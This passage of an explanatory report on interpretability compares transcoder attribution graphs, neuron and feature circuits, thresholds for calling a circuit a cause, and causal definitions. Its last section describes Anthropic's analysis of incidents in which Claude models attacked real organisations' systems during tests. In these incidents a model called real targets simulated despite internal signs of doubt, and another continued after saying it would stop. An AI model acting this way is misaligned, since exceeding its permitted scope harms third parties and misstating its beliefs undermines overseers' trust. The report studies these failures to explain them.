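| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from longer paths. On another prompt, the average path from token to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate transcoders. If 80% of every node's input is error-free, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 41%.

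Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match what the model does. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose computation is known. There, a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps, which reproduces the model's behaviour by a different mechanism. A graph that skips real steps has fewer places for error nodes to enter, so it can get a higher replacement score than an accurate one.

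Averages over many prompts are more informative than a single example. Zhuo and colleagues scored four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on the same 100 prompts. The best averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training these transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts and transcoders differ as well as the models, so these figures do not show that GPT-2's behaviour is better explained than Qwen's.

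The number of active features also affects the replacement score. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. It left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, against 27% for the best, but it had 452 active features per token, against 360. More features give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. A graph that includes all of the model's own neurons would be far too big to read. It would still score 1.0, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, because nothing is left to reconstruct.

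Pruning makes a graph readable but lowers its score, because the removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt that ends in an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

The diagrams in published case studies are usually even simpler, because researchers pick out the most interesting features and combine similar ones into labelled groups. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave these diagrams unscored, since they omit necessary but dull features, such as those that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version of both scores, taken from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, in which only grouped features count as explained. Anyone who presents such a diagram as the explanation of a failure should report the stricter scores, because the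 ordinary scores measure the full graph, which the reader doesn't see.

### Checks in the original model

Even a graph with no error nodes describes only the replacement model, and the original model could produce the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features inside the original model.

On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much the later features changed. The ranking of these changes agreed fairly well with the ranking of influences in the graph, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean identical rankings). Some of this agreement is expected because, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows almost automatically from how the researchers computed the edge. The real test is whether effects further along the chain also appear.

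Those indirect effects are less reliable. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the results one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the effects differed more in size than in direction.

In a case study from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to activate features for saying "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", as the graph implies.

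Predictions of exact outputs are less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for a number ending in 6 on the problem 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

These experiments also can't be used to calculate how much of an output the features cause. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal value, whereas a simple ablation sets them to zero. They suspect this is because the features only partly capture the mechanism. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect.

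Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They add that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is their judgement of their own method, not a measurement. But it may be the most useful number in either paper for someone investigating a failure, because it reflects how often a graph taught the researchers anything, which the two scores do not measure.

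### Feature circuits and neuron circuits

Researchers can also test circuits of learned features by ablation, using the same F as for circuits of heads. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) did this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, treating both sparse autoencoder features and the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes, and compared these circuits with circuits of neurons. The last row of the table gives the result, mentioned earlier, that Arora and colleagues obtained with neurons in a larger model.

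| Model | Nodes | Circuit size | Share of behaviour recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Features | 100 | More than half |
| Pythia-70M | Neurons | About 1,500 | Half |
| Gemma-2-2B | Features | 500 | More than half |
| Gemma-2-2B | Neurons | About 50,000 | Half |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | About 200 | Nearly all |

Marks and colleagues found an equally strong advantage for features when they removed components. Ablating a few features eliminated the behaviour, while doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

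Several caveats apply to these scores. Marks and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. Error nodes also improved the feature circuits' scores. One error node can carry everything the features at its location miss, so it is hardly comparable to one neuron. When the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance fell severely. Finally, the circuits they labelled by hand were much less faithful. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", they chose circuits small enough to annotate, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both had an F of 0.21, so the labelled features account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

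Arora and colleagues explain why neurons had looked so much worse than sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had counted the coordinates of an MLP's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just after the MLP's nonlinear step, where the architecture gives each coordinate a separate role. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

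They also repeated the Dallas study with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the ones in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of each group altered the model's top answer in every case but one.

Learned features therefore aren't necessary for a small, faithful circuit, at least on these tasks. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so whatever a neuron circuit fails to explain lies in parts of the model that one can find and test. But the neurons in a 200-neuron circuit aren't necessarily understandable, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

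Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons performed clearly worse than transcoders, but they only tried discarding neurons with weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirm that this works badly by itself. However, when they added a learned linear correction to the output of the strongest neurons, the resulting model matched the original's output more closely than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, so some of what they reconstruct probably has little effect on the model's behaviour.

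Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 published transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies often account for about half or more of all feature activity. The other features varied more than the copies when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. A feature that appears in the explanation of a failure may thus partly reflect one training run, so it would be sensible to repeat the analysis with a second transcoder.

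Learned features have an advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases and checked whether each unit's strongest activation was on its phrase. This was true for 76% of the phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes a bolder case for neurons, estimating from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one function. For now, neurons look like the better starting point for measuring how much of a failure a circuit explains, and learned features remain useful for describing it.

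### From one prompt to a class of failures

A high score on one failing prompt means that the graph traces most of the influence on that output through features, but those features may not explain why the output was wrong. The graph usually traces the logit of the chosen token, so much of it may explain why the model named an Australian city at all. Since the edges are linear, an investigator can instead trace the logit difference between "Sydney" and "Canberra".

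The average scores also come from unrepresentative prompts. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model predicted the correct next token, so their averages of 0.617 and 0.902 include no failures. Failures often involve unusual inputs, which transcoders may reconstruct badly. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

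Some failures happen because a feature does not activate. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining a made-up answer requires explaining why these features were inactive, but a standard graph omits inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including features active on either. An investigator could similarly pair each failing prompt with a close variant that the model gets right.

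Two failures of the same kind may not share features. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Different features in two graphs therefore don't prove two mechanisms, and a group of features found on one prompt may be absent from another.

To make a claim about the whole class of failures, an investigator needs evidence beyond the graph. One approach is to trace a few failures, fix the list of features and the size of the intervention, and then apply the intervention to failures not used in the search. Comparing the share it corrects with the share corrected by intervening on random features of similar strength shows how far the explanation extends. The investigator should also run the intervention on prompts the model gets right, to see what it breaks, and report how many graphs were too unclear to use. If only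 ten of 40 failures yield readable graphs, the other 30 remain unexplained until someone tests them, even if all ten graphs score perfectly.

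## How much explained behaviour is enough to name a cause

A researcher who finds that a circuit recovers 80% of a failure still has to decide whether to call the circuit the cause. Several cut-offs exist, but few come with an argument for the particular number.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Under one common rule, a circuit is faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the behaviour. The rule comes from Hanna and colleagues, who aimed for circuits that contained 1–2% of a model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance, but did not derive the 85% figure. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, cite them for this threshold and use it to decide which of their own circuits are faithful. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, is stricter and does not call anything below 85% a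 circuit.

Mechanistic Validity, a website with no named author, sets out criteria for judging claims about circuits. Its page *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency* requires a circuit to recover at least 70% of the behaviour. The page calls this threshold standard but gives no source for it. It also tells researchers to state their threshold in advance.

Under a second page, *Criterion E4 — Effect Magnitude*, a single component can belong to the main mechanism if it accounts for at least 10% of the logit difference, and is a minor contributor if it accounts for less than 5%. The stated reason is that a head contributing 3% should not rank with one contributing 60%. That is a good reason to have a minimum, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be 10%.

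The 10% rule also disadvantages redundant components, because it counts only the behaviour lost when a component is ablated. Ablating all three name movers in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by only 5% in one study and 11% in another, so they are borderline even as a group.

In lawsuits over harmful exposures, courts have often required a relative risk above 2, meaning that exposed people fall ill more than twice as often as unexposed people. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that, if the two groups are otherwise comparable, a relative risk above 2 means that a person who was exposed and fell ill would, more probably than not, have stayed well without the exposure. This cut-off is better justified than 85%, 70% or 10%, which are conventions, because it follows from the legal standard of "more probable than not".

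### How a cut-off can decide the finding

Elimadi's study shows how much can depend on a convention. Elimadi tested whether adversarial training, which exposes a model to small disturbances chosen to make it fail, makes the model's circuits smaller. One copy of GPT-2 small was trained normally and another adversarially, on the same text. Both still got more than 99% of IOI prompts right. Elimadi then counted the edges each model needed to reach a given F.

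| F required | Normal model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Someone using the 70% rule would conclude that adversarial training makes the circuit larger. At 85%, adversarial training makes no difference to the circuit's size, and at 95% it makes the circuit one-eighth the size. The normal model's circuit at 95% contains about half of the model's edges.

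Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, which excludes the only comparison, at 70%, where the normal model had the smaller circuit. This probably matters little, because that result did not hold in a second pair of models, trained on different text. The adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit at 90% and 95% in both pairs, and so did all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks. The ties are less certain, because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so circuits that tied could still differ in size.

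He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, find something similar when they define a circuit as the smallest set of components for which more than a chosen share of activation swaps succeed. With a 95% cut-off, models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in random seed needed two or three heads for IOI. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A circuit can therefore seem to grow just because a score fell below the cut-off.

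The choice of measure matters as much as the number it produces. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared two ways of finding the edges responsible for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. One searched directly from input to output. The other used the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations that earlier researchers had found controls whether it refuses a request. This method searched first for edges leading to the refusal direction in a middle layer, then for edges leading from it to the output.

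The two-stage circuit recovered 84.87% of the refusal signal with 8,699 edges and 85.61% with 10,699. Only the larger version passes the 85% rule, but 64 test prompts are too few to conclude much from a difference of 0.74 percentage points. The direct circuit with 10,699 edges recovered 71.10%, which passes the 70% rule.

Those scores come from the model's logits at the end of the prompt. The researchers also had the model write out its answers:

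| What stays intact | Share of harmful requests refused | Share of lost refusals restored |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 98.4% | 100% |
| Two-stage circuit | 90.6% | 88% |
| Direct circuit | 51.6% | 30% |
| Nothing (refusal direction deleted) | 31.3% | 0% |

A circuit that passes the 70% rule on logits thus restores less than a third of the behaviour that users would see.

The opposite happened with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic and looked for the circuit responsible. A circuit of 99,979 edges recovered 76.8% of the model's preference for sycophantic answers over normal ones, so it fails the 85% rule. But when the model wrote answers with only this circuit intact, another model rated their sycophancy at 75.1 on average. The whole model scored 80.5 when instructed to be sycophantic and 22.8 when instructed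 not to be. The circuit recovers about 91% of the difference between those two scores, which would pass the rule.

A circuit can also score highly without explaining the original failure. The researchers reduced sycophancy by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations as it writes. A circuit of 2,998 edges carried 91.6% of the steering effect. But when they changed the sycophantic model's activation only along that direction, to match its activation under the opposite instruction, its preference for sycophantic answers fell by only 29.7%. Changing everything except that direction reduced the preference by 48.5%. The small circuit therefore explains how steering works, but it may not explain why the model was sycophantic.

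### What "the cause" could mean

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its scores would support a causal claim. They recommend that researchers say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. The relevant assumptions depend on what "cause" means.

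In the earlier case of two routes, A and B, either route alone is enough to produce a wrong answer, and both are active on a prompt that the model gets wrong. The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes this test as perhaps the most widely used in personal injury and similar cases. Ablating either route leaves the other to produce the wrong answer, so by this test neither route caused it.

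The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed probabilities in place of a single verdict. Tian and Pearl define three:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the failure would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the failure would have happened with the cause, given that neither happened.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the failure would happen with the cause and would not happen without it.

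Suppose the two routes are active independently of each other and B is active on 30% of prompts. If A is active and the model fails, removing A prevents the failure only when B is inactive, so A's PN is 70%. If A is inactive and the model doesn't fail, B must be inactive too. Switching A on would produce the failure, so A's PS is 100%. A's PNS is 70%. If B were instead active on 80% of prompts, A's PN and PNS would both fall to 20%, although nothing about A would have changed.

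The courts' rule gives matching results. The model always fails when A is active, and it fails 30% of the time when A is not, so the relative risk is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. If the two groups are comparable and the cause never prevents the outcome:

PN = 1 − 1 / relative risk

This gives 70%. When B is active on 80% of prompts, the relative risk is 1.25, which is too low for a court to name A as the cause.

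Epidemiologists have to estimate PN from such frequencies because they cannot rerun a patient's life without the exposure. An investigator can rerun a model with the circuit ablated, so PN is roughly the share of failures that the ablation corrects. To estimate PS, the investigator would copy the circuit's activations from a failure into runs on prompts the model gets right, and count how often the model then fails. PS differs from F, which measures what the circuit does with everything else ablated.

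Probabilities still do not say what caused one particular failure. If both routes were active on that prompt, the PN of each is zero. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with this by testing whether the outcome depends on the cause under some change of circumstances. As Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate it, an event is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

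1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some setting of other variables, called a contingency, changing the event changes the outcome. If the event stays as it was, the outcome must still happen in that contingency, even when any of the remaining variables are put back to their original values.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

Route A qualifies because the failure depends on A in the contingency where B is off. B qualifies for the same reason. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows only contingencies that hold variables at the values they actually had. B was on, so the test cannot switch it off, and only the pair of routes counts as a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies this version to a forest fire. Lightning and an arsonist are one joint cause if either alone was enough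 to start the fire, and two separate causes if the fire needed both.

The result under this definition is different if B is a backup that A suppresses. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the causal model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes under the original definition. If the model also includes whose rock hit, only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern and Pearl therefore hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a particular causal model. Someone using a circuit graph that shows which heads exist but not which were suppressed could likewise identify the wrong causes.

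If a failure persists after an investigator ablates route A, route B may have been active all along or may have taken over only after the ablation. The investigator can tell these apart by ablating A while freezing B at its activations from the original failure. If the failure then disappears, B was only a backup and A was the cause. If it persists, both routes were already producing the wrong answer.

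Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. For A, only B must be switched off, so A's responsibility is 1/2. With three redundant routes, each would have a responsibility of 1/3. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

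| Definition | Either route is enough | Both routes are needed | B is a backup that A suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither | Each | Neither |
| PN on this prompt | 0 for each | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| Actual cause (original) | Each | Each | A only |
| Actual cause (modified) | The pair | Each | A only |
| Responsibility | 1/2 for each | 1 for each | 1/2 for A, 0 for B |

Like ablation shares, degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They also ignore the size of an effect. A route that strongly favours the wrong answer and one that is barely enough to produce it both get 1/2.

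### Causes that ablation misses

Searches that ablate one component at a time tend to miss redundant routes. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that two routes active at once are harder to find than a suppressed backup. Researchers can look for a backup after ablating the components they already know, but if neither active route shows an effect alone, they have no obvious place to start.

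Researchers can also miss causes that work through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would have survived without the boulder too. In a model, one component can have a large effect on a second without measurably changing the output. A search that keeps only components with a large enough effect on the output will discard the first component.

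A published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70m included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the target instead of the output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences. The original circuit had therefore included a cause of the behaviour but left out the earlier features that produced it.

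To catch redundant routes, Mueller recommends a version of the two-way search described earlier. This version includes a component if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if activating it where it is normally inactive produces the behaviour.

One objection is that effects in neural networks come in degrees, so a partly redundant cause should still have a small effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually drop effects below an arbitrary cut-off, so they can still miss such a cause. Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated fully redundant causes acting at the same time in a large language model, and that parallel effects usually add up. Researchers have since measured OR gates in GPT-2 small that are close to fully redundant, since ablating either route removed only a few percent of the effect.

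### Choosing a standard

The best argument for a single fixed threshold is that it stops researchers from changing the standard after they see their results. It would also make claims from different papers easier to compare, but only if the papers measured the same thing. The IOI circuit's score varies so widely with the method that an 85% threshold means little unless the ablation, the prompts and the measure are also fixed.

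It also takes more tests to tell which side of a threshold a score falls on when the score is close to it. The evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, as He and colleagues show, so a circuit 1 percentage point away needs about 100 times as many tests as one 10 points away.

An investigator can choose a threshold in advance, based on how the explanation will be used. In the invented failure described earlier, the wrong answer leads by 4.0 logits in the whole model and trails by 1.0 in the empty model. If an engineer plans to stop the failure by disabling the circuit, the lead has to fall to zero, so N must be at least 4.0 / 5.0, or 80%. The circuit alone favours the wrong answer if F exceeds 1.0 / 5.0, or 20%. The circuit in that example, with an F of 70% and an N of 50%, meets the threshold for F but not the one for N. With either threshold, the investigator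 would still have to check individual prompts.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, similarly wants researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data. He and colleagues did something like this for seven language models. They registered 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism, along with the expected number of tests, and confirmed 220. The main weakness of this approach is that someone with an interest in the result can choose an unreasonably easy threshold, even if registration makes that choice visible. The approach also requires failures that the investigator did not use to find the circuit, and there may be very few of these after an incident.

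Another option is to drop thresholds and ask only whether a circuit explains the failure better than other candidates. Because all the candidates are tested with the same prompts, ablation and measure, an odd choice of method is less likely to decide the result. The two-stage refusal circuit did better than the direct one of the same size on both logits and written answers, and that result doesn't depend on the 85% rule. But if all the candidates are poor, the best might recover only 20% of a failure, and an engineer still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. Elimadi's results also show that the best circuit can change with the score required, so a fair comparison should cover a range of circuit sizes.

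The sycophancy results show most clearly why separate thresholds are needed. A circuit of 9,776 edges had an F of only 16.9% but an N of 101.1%. Removing the circuit eliminated the model's preference for sycophantic answers, but the circuit alone could produce little of that preference. No single score could show both results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists necessity, sufficiency and specificity as separate scores. When the behaviour is a failure, error agreement should be included as another separate score.

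Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page combines separate tests into five levels, from "proposed" to "validated", and the weakest kind of evidence limits the level. In its *Case Study*, the IOI circuit therefore reaches only "causally suggestive" despite the 87% recovery, partly because the researchers had not tested whether removing the circuit also harms other tasks. But the case study also mixes up the results of two tests. It reports 87% as the drop caused by ablating the circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues got that figure by ablating everything else.

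Requiring a circuit to pass every test can exclude real causes. On that site, a claim cannot rise above "proposed" unless ablating the circuit changes the behaviour, so a claim about one of two redundant routes could never rise, even if that route was producing the wrong answer. If both routes are needed, neither can pass a sufficiency test on its own. When a circuit fails one test, researchers should look for redundancy or missing parts before downgrading the claim.

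The most defensible standard is probably to run separate tests, with thresholds chosen in advance to suit the purpose, and to compare the circuit with rival circuits. This takes more work than applying the 85% rule, but it gives a reason for each threshold.

### Proposed wording

The table below lists the evidence needed to use each of four ordinary phrases. It is a proposal, not an established standard. The evidence must come from failures that the investigator did not use to find the circuit. Each row after the first also requires the evidence for "a contributor".

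| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A correlate | The circuit's activity differs between failures and successes, but no intervention has shown that it affects the failure |
| A contributor | Ablating the circuit weakens the push towards the wrong answer, or switching it on strengthens that push, by more than the same change to random components does |
| A cause | Ablating the circuit restores the right answer more often than ablating random components does, if necessary while other named components are ablated or frozen |
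| The main cause | Ablating the circuit alone corrects more than half of the failures, the circuit by itself gives the same wrong answer on more than half, and no rival of similar size does clearly better |

The requirement of more than half comes from the legal standard of "more probable than not". If ablating the circuit corrects more than half of a group of failures, a failure picked at random from that group probably depended on the circuit. Someone with more at stake could set a higher figure in advance.

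If two active routes can each produce a failure alone, each can be called a cause, because the failure depends on it once the other is ablated. But only the pair can be the main cause. If both routes are needed, again only the pair can be the main cause, because neither can reproduce the failure alone. A backup that was inactive during the failure is not a cause of it, even if it could have produced the same answer.

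On this scale, the cryptography feature that was active when GPT-2 small failed on sentences about keys is a correlate, because ablating it did not help. The 26-head IOI circuit is not the main cause of GPT-2 small's errors on the IOI task, because it reproduces only about 15% of them. The 9,776-edge sycophancy circuit looks like a cause, and the 99,979-edge one looks like the main cause. Both labels would be provisional, because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not compare these circuits' effects on written answers with those of random circuits of the same size.

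The table omits "the cause" because that phrase implies that nothing else in the model was also producing the failure. Even a 100% recovery score cannot establish this. An investigator would have to rule out every other active route, including combinations of components that show no effect when tested individually.

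## How incident reports state partial causes

AI companies now publish long accounts of incidents in which their models acted against instructions. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones for their underlying "motives". In the investigations below, the investigators relied on what a model wrote, how it behaved after they edited its context, and what they could read from its activations with tools, rather than on circuit scores. This evidence was also partial, and they had to express that in their reports.

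### Anthropic's assessment of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. The instructions had said that there was no internet access, so Anthropic spent much of the assessment on whether the models took real systems for simulated ones. It studied three of the incidents in depth, using four methods:

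| Method | What the researchers did | Main weakness, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working | Models do not write down everything they are thinking |
| Follow-up questions | Cut the transcript off at some point, inserted a question and sampled the answer | The answers change with the wording of the question |
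| Interpretability tools | Translated the model's activations into words | The tools can give false descriptions and are hard to interpret |
| Resampling | Edited the transcript and ran the model again from that point | The edited transcript may not reproduce the real conditions |

Anthropic trusts the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. None of the four methods identifies a circuit. Anthropic did not run part of a model in isolation or report what share of the behaviour any set of components produced.

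Anthropic gathered the internal evidence by applying two tools to Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, which had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written description, and the template lens scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. The template lens detected signals for words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in a matched control (8.2%). The model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not.

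Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. It also reports that in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these phrases may simply describe the text, since the model was arguing in those answers that its environment was simulated.

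This caution followed a mistake. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said. One reason was a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the incident separately. They judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

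Anthropic also looked for the source of this biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them.

A more informative experiment started from a copy of Mythos 5 midway through training. Anthropic compared the finished model with a version that had received more alignment tasks, which reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the finished model and 2.8 in the version with more alignment tasks. Anthropic concludes that leaving out some of these tasks likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. "Contributed" is appropriate because the experiment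 shows that more of these tasks would have reduced the behaviour, but doesn't identify what had produced it by the midpoint.

### Why these rates are not shares of the failure

The 19% is the share of the model's actions for which the signal of hidden doubt was present. It doesn't measure how much of the incident hidden doubt explains. The signal would explain none of the incident if suppressing it would have changed none of the model's actions. With the same 19%, it could explain the whole incident if it was essential to one early action on which all the later ones depended.

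The 11.6% is even further from measuring a share of the failure, because it counts positions in sentences, most of which were harmless. The useful figure is its difference from the control, 3.4 percentage points. Anthropic gives no control rate for the 19%, so readers can't tell how often the autoencoder describes an environment as real when the model has no such doubt.

Signals that the model doubted whether the environment was simulated are evidence about whether its stated confidence was genuine. They do not explain why the model continued, because such doubt is a reason to stop.

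On the scale of wording proposed earlier, even a "correlate" has to differ between failures and successes. Both Mythos 5 figures come from a single failed run, so they cannot show such a difference. Anthropic did compare failures with successes for an internal research model, which it asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 responses, the model said it would not, but carried on with the task anyway. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these and no reliable sign in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This sign is a possible correlate, but a weak one, because at a rate of about 5% a small comparison group would often contain no cases by chance, and Anthropic does not give the size of the group.

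In Anthropic's simulated re-creations of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people or bots it met as part of the exercise. The 76% and 24% figures describe what the model wrote when it failed, but they don't measure how many failures depended on the beliefs it expressed. Measuring that would require changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's actions changed too.

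### Changing the context

Anthropic edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, making it clearer that the systems were real, and then resampled what followed. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model's stated view of its surroundings therefore seems to have had little influence on what it did, at least while some doubt remained. An explicit statement that a system was live on the public internet did stop the model from using its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

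In another experiment, the researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Share of replays that stopped at once |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Last thing in the context | 90% |

Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. The 90% is a share of failures repaired, like the share Anthropic repaired in Haiku by suppressing its refusal feature, and does not mean that the lack of a reminder caused 90% of the failure. The figure also depends heavily on a choice the researchers made, just as a circuit's score depends on the ablation, so reporting only the 90% or only the 40% would mislead readers.

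The same kind of experiment shows that similar incidents can have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company, and on replay it acted against the company's site in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate at 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, removing two-thirds of the behaviour, and a direct message from the operator removed all of it. This model's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, which an average over all the incidents would have hidden.

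Replays can also show that the original transcript was unusual. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed down within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs.

Resampling starts partway through a transcript that already contains the model's earlier actions, so some of the misbehaviour may just continue them. Anthropic therefore also ran the simulated re-creations from the beginning, but in those the model would be right to conclude that its environment was a simulation.

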